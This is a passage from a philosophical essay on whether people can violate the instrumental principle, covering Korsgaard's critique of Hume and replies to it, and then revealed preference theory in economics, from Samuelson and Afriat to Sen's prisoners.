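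This test can go wrong in several ways. The other man might accept the appointment to please the doctor. Howard might decline it because he expects to run away and does not want to waste everyone's time, or he might take no precautions because he does not expect to panic. A failure to precommit is therefore weak evidence that his aversion is always strong. Some people also picture needles vividly however distant the injection is, and feel sick at the mere word. If Howard were like that, his aversion might have a force of 12 every day of his life, although its lasting strength was 4. He would then make the same choices about injections as the man whose lasting aversion is 12, but Sinhababu would call only Howard irrational. To tell the two men apart, we would need other evidence, such as what Howard chose after taking a sedative, and that would help only if we assumed that the sedative made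 the image less vivid without changing the desire.

Even clear precommitment is compatible with Sugden's interpretation. Perhaps Howard's aversion is 4 in March and 12 in June, and neither figure is its real strength. He would then book the appointment in March, pay the deposit and try to escape in June, just as Sinhababu predicts. Precommitment is evidence against a constant aversion of 12, but it cannot show that the March figure is the aversion's real strength. Sugden gives the example of someone who normally wants tea at breakfast but one morning, perhaps because he smells someone else's coffee, wants coffee and drinks it. While drinking it, he can truthfully say that he prefers tea, because he normally does, but it does not follow that he has made an error this morning.

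Sugden also doubts that calm desires provide a fixed baseline. On the way to work, a man may be moved mostly by a calm desire for income, and at home by a calm desire for his children's welfare. How much each desire influences him depends on where he is and what he has been thinking about, and Hume's theory gives no reason to treat either setting as the correct one for comparing their strength. Sinhababu can reply that a desire's lasting strength is whatever explains the whole pattern of a person's motivation, including how it varies between settings. This gives good reason to believe that lasting desires exist. But Sugden's tea drinker has a stable pattern too, so the existence of a lasting desire does not settle whether acting against it is a failure.

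### The Classical Argument

Korsgaard would reply that judging Howard by his "real" desires depends on a further requirement of reason. Sinhababu objects to the phrase "really want", because there is surely a sense in which he really wants the dessert that will ruin his diet. His main answer is that he has added no requirement and has only said which measure of desire the Humean theory of rationality uses, without calling any desire rational or irrational in itself.

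Why would anyone think that a follower of Hume had to use the other measure? Sinhababu traces the idea to what the philosopher Mark Schroeder calls the Classical Argument, which derives a theory of reasons from a theory of motivation. A person has a reason to do something only if she can be motivated to do it, motivation requires desire, and so having a reason requires having a desire. When we extend it from reasons to rational action, the argument goes like this:

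1. It is rational for a person to do something only if she is most motivated to do it.
2. She is most motivated to do something only if she desires it most.
3. So it is always rational for her to do what she desires most.

If the first premise is true, it can only be rational for people to do what they are most motivated to do. People always do that, so nobody could act irrationally. At the clinic, Howard is more motivated to refuse the injections than to have them, by 12 to 10, so by this premise it would not be rational for him to have them. Sinhababu agrees that anyone who relies on this argument is open to Korsgaard's objection, and he advises followers of Hume to drop the argument.

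They then need some other reason to believe the Humean theory of rationality. Sinhababu suggests defending it as the best account of our intuitions about what people have reason to do. Following Schroeder, he says the theory explains why some reasons apply to everyone and others only to some people. It also seems to him that a recovering smoker has no more reason to smoke in a smoky bar than while out jogging, although he is much more motivated to in the bar. Judging people by their lasting desires, rather than by how strongly those desires move them at the moment, fits this intuition. The defence is incomplete because Sinhababu does not try to show that the Humean theory fits our intuitions better than its rivals.

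I think this answers the charge that a follower of Hume must equate the rational action with the actual one, but it does less to explain why lasting desires have authority. If we choose the measure because it gives the right verdicts about smokers and dieters, we rely on our judgments about who is irrational, and Korsgaard can ask what justifies those judgments. The fact that a state lasts is not enough to give it authority. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man disposed to turn on any radio that he sees is off. Quinn could not see how this disposition gave the man even a slight reason to turn on radios, and he would presumably have said the same if it had lasted for decades.

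Hubin replies that a disposition to do something is different from a favourable attitude towards it. People who tend to fall asleep at department meetings do not thereby value sleeping there. Sinhababu can say something similar, because in his view desires produce pleasure and displeasure and direct our attention, as well as moving us to act. Hubin suspects that Quinn would not have been satisfied. Even if the man enjoyed the sound of radios and regretted every silent one, Quinn could still have asked why any of this gave the man a reason.

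### Norms without a ground

Hubin thinks that followers of Hume should stop trying to answer this question, and he explains why by comparing reasons with laws. Legal positivists hold that law is purely a human product. A statute is valid because someone enacted it in accordance with a more basic law, and that law may be valid because of one more basic still, but the chain has to end somewhere. Hans Kelsen thought that lawyers presuppose the validity of the most basic norm, while H. L. A. Hart thought that the question of its validity does not arise. For Hart, the basic rule is the test that people in a society accept for deciding what counts as valid law, and asking whether the rule itself is valid is like asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris is correct.

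Hubin argues that, in the same way, a person's ultimate ends are neither rational nor irrational. They are facts about her psychology, and for an action to be rationally advisable for her is just for it to stand in the right relation to those facts. The ends don't need any authority of their own to pass on to the means. Hubin compares Korsgaard's demand for a reason to have the end to Kelsen's search for the validity of the basic norm.

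Hubin accepts that this makes rational advisability less impressive than many philosophers want it to be. Calling an action advisable in this sense only means that it best serves the agent's ends, and we may still hope that she does something else. He would urge people with Nazi values to act against those values. Someone who does not care which actions serve her own ends has not made an error that Hubin could point out to her.

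Hubin still needs people to be able to fail. His example is Amelia, who predictably says things that start a quarrel with her overbearing mother. She says them voluntarily, but she neither wants a quarrel nor is trying to start one. This is enough to refute a theory that infers ends directly from conduct, but whether it answers Korsgaard depends on details that Hubin leaves open. If Amelia does not realise what her remarks will do, she is only mistaken. She resembles Howard only if she knows that they will start a quarrel and makes them anyway. Hubin does not explain how that could happen, though Sinhababu's theory suggests that she might do it because the satisfaction of answering back is more vivid to her than the prospect of a spoiled afternoon.

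In another version of the story, Amelia pursues harmony because she thinks it will eventually lead to a healthier relationship, when she would do better to stand up to her mother. Hubin says she ought to change what she pursues, but he grants that she is not irrational as long as she does not know this. Amelia may even have a reason to give up an end. If a healthy relationship is impossible and she keeps wasting effort on it, she would achieve more of her other ends by no longer valuing it. A follower of Hume can therefore criticise ultimate ends, but only for getting in the way of other ends.

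### Giving up the norm

Finlay would give up the instrumental norm altogether. He holds that, to be a command of reason, the norm would have to be one that people can violate. It would also have to be a reasonable expectation, one whose legitimacy people can recognise just by exercising their reason. He argues that no version he examines meets both conditions.

He starts with the instruction to take the means to whatever one desires, and revises it until it is reasonable. It cannot require people to take means that are beyond them or that they do not know about. If a man wants to give his wife a sapphire ring and could get one only by stealing it, he is not rationally required to steal, so he must be free to give up the end. The norm also cannot apply to someone who merely desires something. Someone who values world peace but believes that it would take the slaughter of half the world's population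 need not start killing or stop valuing peace. The final version therefore applies to intentions rather than desires. If a person intends an end and believes that some action open to him is necessary for it, he ought either to intend that action or to stop intending the end.

Finlay finds this reasonable, but only because nobody can fail to comply. To intend an end is to intend to act so as to bring it about, which includes doing whatever is necessary. Finlay answers the objection that we do not intend everything we knowingly do by distinguishing means from side effects. A man who turns on the light to avoid stepping on a kitten may know that he will startle the fish without intending to, because he thinks that turning on the light, not startling the fish, will let him see the kitten. An intention directs a person's deliberation towards a target. As long as the man's deliberation is directed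 towards seeing the kitten and he believes that he must turn on the light to see it, his deliberation is also directed towards turning on the light.

Finlay discusses a smoker who resolves never to smoke again, starting now, and later lights a cigarette. Finlay says he cannot imagine this man still intending never to smoke again. The smoker may have abandoned the end, or replaced it with a new one ("this will be the last"), or he may be deceiving himself that the deadline has not yet passed. Likewise, Howard may wish for a long life as the nurse puts the needle away, but it is hard to see in what sense he still intends to have one.

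This describes both men persuasively, but it treats every apparent failure to take the means as a sign that the person has dropped the end. The same inference made failure impossible in Korsgaard's version of Hume. Finlay, however, bases the inference on an account of what intentions are, and he accepts the consequence that there is no norm. His opponents have to find some other sign that a person intends an end. Joseph Raz suggests that feelings of conflict, guilt and remorse also bear on whether someone still has the end, but Finlay replies that people can have these feelings about ends they only desire.

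A harder case for Finlay is a person whose rage makes her overlook an intention she has never given up. We normally say that people keep their intentions while thinking about something else, just as we say that the sleeping smoker wants to quit. Finlay suggests that her memory may have failed, or that she did not really have the intention at that moment. He adds that such cases are not what philosophers usually mean by instrumental irrationality. This last point is fair, since Howard has forgotten nothing, but it leaves at least one way people might break the norm.

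Finlay thinks we can still call people irrational. When a furious footballer commits a foul that loses his team the match, we call him irrational because a fleeting desire has overridden a stable one. This is close to Sinhababu's diagnosis of Howard, but Finlay does not think the footballer has disobeyed a command of reason. He holds that every "ought" is relative to some end. When someone watching a crime documentary says that the murderer should have used a gun, she is only taking up the murderer's point of view for a moment.

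Finlay goes this far for a strategic reason. He thinks that if followers of Hume accept one command of reason that does not depend on desire, they have no principled ground for doubting that there are others, including Kant's moral law. Smith sees no such danger, because in his view a rule about what to want *given* what one already wants is very different from a rule about what to want in the first place. I think Smith is right that accepting the first rule does not commit anyone to the second. But he can no longer reject Kant's law merely because it is presented as a requirement of reason, and would need a different argument against it.

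Suppose Howard, at the clinic, asks why he should act on his desire to live, which moves him with a force of 10, when his fear moves him with a force of 12. Sinhababu can tell him that his lasting desires determine what is rational, and Hubin can tell him that the injections are advisable because they serve what he values. Finlay would say that he ought to have them from the point of view of his desire to live, and ought not to from the point of view of his fear. Howard could accept all of this and still ask why he should act on the desire to live rather than on the fear. Korsgaard thinks a theory of practical reason must answer that question, while Hubin and Finlay think no further question remains.

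## Does Korsgaard's own account avoid the problem?

If people's ends are whatever they pursue, as Korsgaard thinks Hume must say, then nobody can fail to take the means to an end. Her own account has to allow for that failure. Her account comes from Kant and depends on a difference between wanting an end and willing it.

Korsgaard treats wanting something and willing it as two different states. A person can merely want something, as she might want the rain to stop. To will an end, Korsgaard writes, is to set oneself to bring it about. Bringing something about means causing it, and people cause things by using means, so a woman who wills to play the piano has determined herself to do what playing takes. If she only wants to play, she has not determined herself to do anything, and she is not irrational if she never practises, because the instrumental principle applies only to the ends she wills.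 Sinhababu, by contrast, measures a single state, desire, in two ways.

Korsgaard (2009), in *The Activity of Reason*, argues that people have wills as well as desires because they are self-conscious. An animal sees something as food or as a predator, and that perception determines what it does. A human being also notices that she is inclined to eat or to run, and then has to decide whether to act on the inclination. Korsgaard thinks an action is a person's own only if it comes from her as a whole, as walking does, and not just from a muscle, like a twitch, or from the ice, like a slip. She also thinks that a person who abandoned an end whenever she was bored or tempted would have no will at all and would be only a heap of impulses.

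### Rules that describe and bind

Korsgaard insists that a principle cannot bind people if they inevitably follow it, yet she also thinks that the instrumental principle describes what people do when they will something. To show that a principle can both bind people and describe what they do, she uses an example she owes to the philosopher Barbara Herman. The rules of English grammar describe how people construct sentences when they speak English, but they also give us grounds for correcting someone who says "she don't". This is possible because speaking English consists in letting these rules guide what one says. Philosophers call such rules constitutive, and Korsgaard thinks that the instrumental principle is constitutive of willing in the same way.

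The rules must guide the speaker; conforming to them is not enough. Suppose someone believes that it is raining, that if it is raining the match is off, and that the match is off, but has never connected the three. Her beliefs conform to logic, but she has not reasoned her way to the last one. She still would not have reasoned if the first two beliefs had caused the third without her noticing. Korsgaard compares the difference to that between jumping off a cliff and falling off it. So a person's behaviour might serve an end perfectly without her willing that end, and an observer could not tell whether she willed it just from the fact that her behaviour served it.

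If Korsgaard is right, the instrumental principle gets its authority from willing itself, because anyone who wills an end is already engaged in the activity the principle governs. In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard (2024) argues that conformity to Kant's moral law, too, is constitutive of action. She also points out that the instrumental principle is not conditional on having a particular end. "You ought to exercise" applies only to people who will to be healthy, or who have some other end that requires exercise, but every rational being ought to take the means to the ends she wills.

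The comparison with grammar is weaker in one respect. English grammar binds people only while they are speaking English, and they can switch to French. Korsgaard thinks we cannot stop willing altogether, because a self-conscious creature has to decide what to do. But we can stop willing any particular end, much as a speaker can switch languages. A woman who gives up the piano for gardening no longer breaks any rule by not practising.

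### Has she stopped willing the end?

Korsgaard's own account seems to face the same difficulty. She writes, "You are not willing the end at all unless you determine yourself" to bring it about, which requires using the means. Suppose the pianist says she wills to play, knows that she must practise tonight, and does not determine herself to practise. It seems to follow that she does not will to play, so she has not violated the instrumental principle, which applies only to ends that she wills. Anyone who stops pursuing an end seems no longer to will it, and then nobody can violate the principle on Korsgaard's account either.

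Lee (2018), in *Willing the End Means Willing the Means*, accepts this result and argues that Kant did too. Kant wrote that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means within his power, "in so far as reason has decisive influence on his actions". Most commentators think this qualification makes the sentence a norm, so that people ought to will the means because a fully rational person would. Lee thinks the sentence only describes what willing is. On this reading, the qualification allows for people who do not know what the means are, since finding them out is a job for reason.

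On Lee's reading, a man who wills to build muscle wills to do whatever it takes, even before he knows what that is. When he learns that it takes exercise, he either wills to exercise or no longer wills to build muscle.

Lee argues against the usual reading on the grounds that neither version of the norm fits what Kant says elsewhere. If Kant meant that anyone who wills an end ought to will the means, then a man who wills a murder ought to will the use of the weapon, which Kant could not accept. If he meant that people ought either to will the means or to give up the end, the requirement would apply to everyone, whatever their ends. It would then be a categorical imperative, and Kant says that there is only one. When Kant says that someone ought to exercise to build muscle, Lee takes him to be stating a fact about causes. Kant remarks that a physician's instructions for curing a man and a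 poisoner's for killing him are of equal worth, since each serves its purpose. Such facts can still guide people, who often settle on an end before they know how to achieve it.

Korsgaard would object that this reading makes it impossible to be irrational about means. Lee replies first that Kant has no place for such irrationality. Kant mentions two ways a person may fail to do what is good. She may not know that it is good, or she may know this and still act on a principle opposed to reason. Lee takes the second to be immorality. Lee also allows for akrasia, acting against one's own judgement about what one ought to do, since a person can judge that she ought to build muscle without willing it.

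Lee also replies that the supposed irrationality is hard to imagine. We understand a man who says that he wants to build muscle but is too lazy to exercise. If he says instead that he *shall* build muscle, that this takes exercise, and that he shall not exercise, we do not know how to understand the first statement. Finlay argues on similar grounds that nobody can break the instrumental norm.

The example shows that announcing both things at once is odd, but most people who fail to take the means make no such announcement. Korsgaard's own examples of what stops people are terror, idleness, shyness and depression. A depressed man who stays in bed every morning may never have decided not to exercise, and it isn't obvious that he has stopped willing the end of building muscle. Lee claims only to have made a preliminary case, which seems fair.

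### Willing an end badly

Korsgaard anticipates the objection in a note. People can determine themselves partially, and so defectively, and she says that something must count as trying to determine oneself and failing. A learner who says "she go to school yesterday" is speaking English, though badly, because the rules generally guide her efforts. If only perfect English counted as English, the rules would cease to apply to a speaker as soon as she broke one. In the same way, people succeed in willing an end only *to the extent* that they follow the instrumental principle.

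Howard might book the course of injections, travel to the clinic, roll up his sleeve, and then pull his arm away. Korsgaard can say that he was willing a long life all along but willed it badly at the last step, much as the learner makes a mistake in a recognisably English sentence. A man who has only remarked that it would be nice to live to ninety has not willed a long life at all.

This makes failure possible again, but it raises the question of how to measure it. Suppose Howard takes four of the five steps and therefore wills a long life to degree four-fifths. His actions then exactly match what he wills. To say that he has failed, Korsgaard has to compare him with someone who wills a long life completely. She can reply that an activity sets a standard for everyone who engages in it, so a clumsy speaker of English falls short of good English rather than meeting a lower standard of her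 own. That reply works only if Howard is still willing a long life when he pulls away, and Korsgaard gives no threshold below which a person no longer wills the end.

As Fix explains, Lavin's *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error* (2004) raises another objection, that Korsgaard's account of agency conflicts with the premise that a norm must be one that people can violate. Korsgaard thinks that anyone who acts is committed to following the instrumental principle because the capacity to act is partly a capacity to follow it. But if an agent must also be able to violate the principle, the capacity to act seems to be partly a capacity to violate it. It is then unclear why acting would commit the agent to following the principle rather than violating it.

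Lavin therefore prefers the weakest version of the premise, which requires only that *some* possible agent could violate the principle. He can then hold that practical thinking has a characteristic kind of defect without claiming that everyone who thinks practically must be liable to it. If he is right, Korsgaard's argument is weaker against a Humean who merely thinks that human beings happen always to take the means they know about, because other agents might not. The weaker premise would not help a theorist who *defines* an end as whatever an agent pursues, because then no possible agent could knowingly fail to pursue her end. Nor would it help Lee find a norm in Kant's sentence, though Lee is not trying to find one there.

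Fix thinks that Lavin has found a real problem but misdiagnosed it by treating the violation of a principle as a second thing that people have the capacity to do. Someone who adds 36 and 18 and gets 2 has exercised her ordinary capacity to add, but badly, rather than a separate capacity for adding wrongly. Similarly, someone who fails to take the means to her end exercises her capacity to act, but imperfectly. This is probably the best way to make sense of Korsgaard's defective willing, since it makes error possible without making error part of what the capacity is for.

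### Commitment without approval

Korsgaard also thinks that choosing an end means endorsing a principle about what one has reason to do. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, objects that this leaves no room for people who choose to do what they think they should not. He imagines resolving, in a spiteful mood, to burn all his roommate's books, without believing anything is good about it. He could fail by forgetting the cookbooks in the kitchen. He therefore has an end, and a standard by which he can fall short of it, although he does not approve of the end at all.

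Wallace also imagines a drinker who decides against his better judgement to buy a bottle of rum, and who drives on when the first shop is closed and the second has none left. Wallace uses "cleverness" for this effectiveness in pursuing an end one thinks is bad. If the drinker knew of one shop that was still open and was still determined to have the rum, but did not go there, he would be irrational. Yet he has no good reason to go there, since he should not be buying rum. Wallace concludes that the instrumental principle only rules out a combination of attitudes, so the drinker can also satisfy it by giving up on the rum.

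Korsgaard dislikes principles of this form and makes fun of them with a recipe. After frying the tomatoes and mushrooms, a cook needs to know whether to add salt. Telling her that either she should add salt or she should have put in black olives by mistake earlier doesn't help. Korsgaard's point is that reasoning moves forward, from an end to the next step. The disagreement affects what we say about Howard, because if giving up the end is one way of complying with the principle, he can comply at the clinic by giving up on a long life just as the needle comes out.

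Wallace explains why the forbidden combination is irrational by appealing to beliefs. He thinks that nobody can intend something without believing it possible. Suppose that the pianist intends to learn, believes that she can learn only if she practises, and believes that she will practise only if she intends to. If she realises that she does not intend to practise, she has to conclude that she cannot learn, which contradicts the belief that she can, which her intention to learn requires. She can remove the contradiction by intending to practise or by giving up her intention to learn.

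She could also remove it by persuading herself, wrongly, that she does intend to practise. Wallace answers that people can normally tell what they intend, so a little reflection would correct the mistake. He adds that if she sincerely believed for long enough that she intended to practise, the belief would start to shape her plans as an intention does. Wallace may underestimate how long someone can keep believing that she will start tomorrow.

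Wallace's derivation makes failure possible but traces it to incoherent beliefs, whereas Korsgaard wants a failure that is practical from the start. Howard need not have incoherent beliefs. If he accepts, as he pulls his arm away, that he will not live past fifty, he has given up that end and satisfied the instrumental principle. Wallace would still call Howard irrational, because he does what he himself thinks worse. In Wallace's view, akratic agents go wrong by having the wrong ends, not by neglecting the means to the ends they have. To detect that failure, an observer would need to know both what Howard is committed to and what he thinks best.

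### What would an observer see?

Suppose two women each buy a piano and book lessons, but neither practises in the first week. One willed to learn and failed, while the other only ever liked the idea of learning. Their behaviour that week is the same, so an observer has to look at its context to tell them apart.

Korsgaard's comparison with grammar suggests what evidence to look for. We recognise a mistake in English partly by the competent English around it, and partly because speakers correct themselves. The shopper in Anscombe's example might notice the margarine in his basket and go back for the butter. Persistence is also evidence, as when the man drives to a third shop for his rum. If one of the women rearranges her shifts to make time for practice, or misses an hour on Monday and does two on Tuesday, that is evidence that she wills to learn.

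Lee's extra hour of practice is not conclusive evidence that she failed to pursue an end she willed. She could say that she dropped the end on Monday and adopted it again on Tuesday, so she never willed it while failing to pursue it. That would not explain the extra hour, since someone with a new end has nothing to make up for. But she might have needed the extra practice anyway for a recital on Friday.

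Wallace observes that when people do not take a means they believe necessary, we tend to doubt that they are really committed to the end. The instrumental principle therefore works partly as a "constraint on interpretation". This is a sensible rule of thumb, because someone who never takes the means probably does not will the end. But an observer who allowed no exceptions would miss any case in which someone wills an end and fails to take the means.

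Fix's arithmetic example raises the same difficulty. If a pupil writes 2 next to the numbers 36 and 18, her answer is wrong if she was adding and right if she was dividing. A teacher who sees that every other answer on the page is a correct sum will assume the pupil was still adding and mark this one wrong.

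## What do choices reveal about preferences in economics?

Economists ask whether a person's purchases could all have come from a single ranking of the things she might have bought, rather than drawing conclusions from one purchase. They say a buyer *reveals a preference* for one bundle of goods over another if she takes the first when she could have afforded the second.

A preference is comparative in a way that an end need not be. Someone may want both to learn the piano and to have quiet evenings, but she prefers one to the other only if she ranks it higher. Korsgaard finds the word "preference" misleading for this reason. She argues that it must refer either to a ranking of what a person ought to pursue or to something natural, such as the relative strength of that person's desires, and that theorists who mean the latter would do better to say so. Many economists would answer that they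 mean only what people choose.

### From utility to choice

Early economists explained purchases by utility, the satisfaction that goods give people, which nobody knew how to measure. By the 1930s, economists usually used utility numbers only to record how a person ranks bundles of goods, so scores of 2 and 1 meant the same as scores of 200 and 1. In 1938, Paul Samuelson complained that even this analysis showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed to derive the theory of demand from a restriction on what people choose, without mentioning anything unobservable.

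Economists now call Samuelson's restriction the weak axiom of revealed preference. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, explain that if one purchase reveals a preference for *x* over *y*, no other purchase should reveal a preference for *y* over *x*. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the restriction to longer cycles, such as *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. He showed that anyone whose purchases avoid all such cycles buys what she would buy if she were maximising some utility function. In the account Beck (2024) gives in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, the research programme was meant to remove utility from economics but produced tools for constructing it.

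Beck distinguishes this programme from two philosophical claims that go by the same name. The first is that economists should use no evidence except people's choices. The second is that a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices. An economist can use the mathematics without accepting either claim, and it is doubtful that Samuelson accepted the second. In *Not a behaviorist*, Moscati (2019) argues that Samuelson favoured ordinal utility from about mid-1938, and that the common picture of him as a committed young behaviourist is wrong.

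### Two trips to the shop

Suppose a woman buys bread and milk two weeks running, and the two prices change places in between.

| Week | Price of a loaf | Price of a carton | She buys | She could have bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | £1 | £2 | 1 loaf and 2 cartons, for £5 | 2 loaves and 1 carton, for £4 |
| Second | £2 | £1 | 2 loaves and 1 carton, for £5 | 1 loaf and 2 cartons, for £4 |

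In the first week she bought one loaf and two cartons, when her £5 could also have bought three loaves and one carton. So she likes what she bought at least as much as that alternative, and must like it better than two loaves and one carton, which is one loaf fewer than the alternative. In the second week she bought two loaves and one carton, when her £5 could also have bought one loaf and three cartons. By the same reasoning, she likes two loaves and one carton better than one loaf and two cartons. No ranking can put each bundle above the other, so she has violated the weak axiom.

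The reasoning assumes that the woman would rather have more bread and milk than less. An economist has to assume something like this about what she wants before her choices can show that she is inconsistent, because someone who is indifferent between all bundles might buy anything. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) makes the point formally by noting that a utility function that gives every bundle the same score fits every possible set of purchases.

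Samuelson and Houthakker worked with a complete account of what a person would buy at any prices. In 1967 Sydney Afriat asked what an economist could conclude from a finite list of purchases, which is all that anyone ever has. His condition, which economists now call the generalised axiom of revealed preference, is that no chain of revealed preferences leads from a bundle back to itself if, at any link, the rejected bundle was strictly cheaper than the one she bought. Obviously, anyone who maximises a utility function that rises with every extra good will meet this condition. Afriat's theorem says that the reverse also holds. If a list of purchases meets the condition, then there is a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function on which every bundle she bought scores at least as high as anything else she could have afforded at the time. (A concave function is one on which,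 roughly, mixtures of two bundles do at least as well as the average of the two.)

The theorem also gives a way to check. The purchases meet the condition exactly when an economist can find a number *u* for each bundle and a positive number *λ* for each occasion such that, for every pair of occasions *s* and *t*,

*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ × (cost of bundle *s* at the prices on occasion *t* − cost of bundle *t* at those prices).

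Here *u* is the utility of a bundle and *λ* is what an extra pound is worth to the buyer. In each week of the example, the bundle she did not buy costs £1 less than the one she bought. The inequalities are therefore *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ − *λ*₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − *λ*₂. Adding them gives *λ*₁ + *λ*₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible if both numbers are positive.

Afriat later proposed a way to measure how badly a buyer fails the test. We count a bundle as a real alternative only if it cost no more than some fraction of what she spent. The conflict lasts until the fraction falls to 0.8, because 0.8 × £5 is £4, the price of the bundle she rejected. We can therefore make sense of her purchases if we allow that she might waste a fifth of her money.

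Choices that pass the test can still fit utility functions that disagree about other choices. Suppose the woman had spent £4 each week and bought more of whatever was cheap: two loaves and one carton in the first week, and one loaf and two cartons in the second. The other bundle would have cost £5 each time, which was over her budget, so neither purchase reveals a preference between the two. At least two utility functions fit both purchases. One is the number of loaves multiplied by the number of cartons. The other, built by Afriat's method, is the smaller of two sums: the loaves plus twice the cartons, and the cartons plus twice the loaves. Suppose she is then offered five loaves and no milk in exchange for her two loaves and one carton. The first function falls from 2 to 0, so she should refuse. The second rises from 4 to 5, so she should accept.

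### What the conflict leaves open

When her purchases do conflict, no single ranking on which more is better could have produced both, but the purchases do not show why. She may have misread a label, which would make one of the purchases a mistake, though the table does not show which. She may have stopped liking milk. The two weeks may have differed in some way that the economist left out, perhaps because her grandchildren came to stay in the first week and drank most of the milk. Or, since she bought more of the more expensive good both times, she may take a high price as a sign of quality, a belief that the table does not record.

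The American economist Murray Rothbard argued in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956) that the possibility of changing tastes invalidated Samuelson's method. He distinguishes consistency from constancy. A person is inconsistent if she prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A* at the same time. The woman with the shopping lacks only constancy, because she preferred one thing one week and another the next, and Rothbard sees "certainly nothing irrational about someone's value scales changing through time". He therefore allows economists to infer from an action only what the person preferred when she acted.

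Rothbard is right that the test assumes that preferences stay constant, and that the purchases cannot establish this. But economists need that assumption to do anything with revealed preferences. They use a person's choices in some situations to predict her choices in others, and they could not do this if her preferences might have changed in between.

### A standard that buyers can violate

No single purchase can violate the weak axiom, since a buyer cannot reveal a preference against a bundle by buying it. An economist who looks at only one evening would conclude that the pianist on the sofa prefers the sofa. But the theory rules out many combinations of choices. This partly answers Korsgaard's complaint that people cannot violate a requirement to pursue whatever they in fact pursue. It also qualifies Wallace and Kiesewetter's remark that virtually any choice can count as an attempt to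 satisfy the chooser's preferences, which is true of any single choice but not of every combination.

The weak axiom is a different standard from the instrumental principle. The woman with the shopping has made inconsistent choices, and she could fix this by changing either one, but she has not failed to take the means to an end. Howard's choices are consistent if he refuses every injection he is offered. If he books a course in March and runs away in June, his choices conflict, provided that his preferences and options stayed the same. But the axiom gives no reason to regard running away as the lapse, because never booking would have been just as consistent as going through with the course.

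If Howard's preferences may change between March and June, he has not even been inconsistent. Rothbard allows for such changes, and Korsgaard's objection applies fully to his position. He responds to the charge that "each individual acts as he desires" means only that each individual acts as he acts. Human action, he says, has motives, unlike the movement of stones and planets, so we can truly say that people act on desires even if we learn what those desires are from their actions. That may keep the statement from being empty, but it still means that nobody can act against his preferences. Economists can avoid this result by assuming that preferences stay constant, but choices do not reveal whether they do.

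Hoffmann (2009), in *The Role of the Instrumental Principle in Economic Explanations*, brings the same dispute into economics. She argues that if preferences are the same as choices, then what people choose is an end rather than a means. On that account, the woman does not buy milk to feed her grandchildren but just prefers the bundle with more milk in it. Hoffmann holds that an economist who wants to explain the purchase as a rational action has to bring back the distinction between means and ends, and a standard for getting from one to the other.

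### Belief and desire together

As the piano case showed, an observer can infer what someone wants from her conduct only if the observer knows what she believes. This is true even of a long and consistent series of choices. Beck borrows an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will make bad predictions about what she will choose to eat next.

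Decision theorists have tried to infer beliefs and desires together from a large enough set of preferences between gambles. If someone's preferences obey certain axioms, a representation theorem lets us represent her as maximising expected utility. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, notes that the theorem economists use most, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, takes the probabilities as given, whereas Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey derived them from preferences too.

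If a woman prefers a ticket that pays a prize if it rains tomorrow to one that pays the same prize if it stays dry, Savage infers that she thinks rain more likely. By comparing tickets on many other events, he can work out the probability she gives to rain. He can then use such probabilities to work out from other gambles how much she values each prize. His axioms require, among other things, that her preferences be complete and transitive. They also require that if two gambles pay the same when it is dry, her preference between them should not depend on what that shared payment is. If she obeys all the axioms, there is exactly one set of probabilities, and one scale of utility apart from the choice of zero and unit, on which she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

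The uniqueness depends on assuming that a prize is worth the same to the agent whatever the weather. Suppose one woman thinks the chance of rain is three-quarters and values a taxi ride home at 8 in any weather. A ticket for the ride if it rains is then worth ¾ × 8 = 6 to her, and a ticket for the ride if it stays dry is worth ¼ × 8 = 2. A second woman thinks the chance of rain is only a half, but values the ride at 12 in the rain and 4 in the dry. The tickets are worth the same to her, since ½ × 12 = 6 and ½ × 4 = 2. If the two women's values for every other prize differ in the same proportions, no choice between gambles will distinguish them, and Savage's method will attribute a three-quarters belief in rain to both.

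Savage's theorem also applies only if a person's preferences satisfy his axioms. These are meant as requirements of rationality, so an observer who uses them to measure someone's beliefs and desires assumes that she is rational in this respect. He may well discover that she breaks an axiom, and then the theorem no longer supplies the probabilities and utilities he would need to say what she really wanted and how far she fell short of it. Computer scientists who infer an artificial agent's goal from its behaviour face a similar difficulty.

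### Choosing from commitment

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen raised an objection to inferring preferences from choices that holds even if we know everyone's beliefs. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), he discusses two prisoners whom the police question separately. Suppose each will serve ten years if both confess and two if neither does, while a prisoner who confesses alone goes free and the other serves twenty. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. Now suppose both care only about their own sentences, but neither confesses, because each follows a rule against letting a partner down. Someone who infers their preferences from their behaviour will conclude that they care about each other's sentences, since people who did would be expected to act the same way. Their actual preferences are selfish, and by those preferences both are better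 off than if both had confessed.

Sen also asked why anyone should find the weak axiom plausible, since economists had not established it by observing shoppers. He thought it seems reasonable because we already assume that people have preferences and that their purchases express them, an assumption the theory was meant to avoid.

Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If hearing that someone is being tortured makes you feel sick and you try to stop it, you act from sympathy, and stopping it makes you feel better. If you feel no worse but try to stop it because you think torture is wrong, you act from commitment. *Instrumental Rationality versus Practical Reason* (Pauer-Studer, 2007) quotes Sen's remark that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". A theory that calls whatever people choose their preference, and equates satisfying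 their preferences with their welfare, cannot account for this gap between choice and welfare.

An economist can accept the point about welfare and still say that choice reveals preference, as long as she stops assuming that people prefer whatever is good for them. The prisoners are a harder case, because they act against their preferences only if we exclude the rule against betraying a partner from what they prefer, as Sen does.

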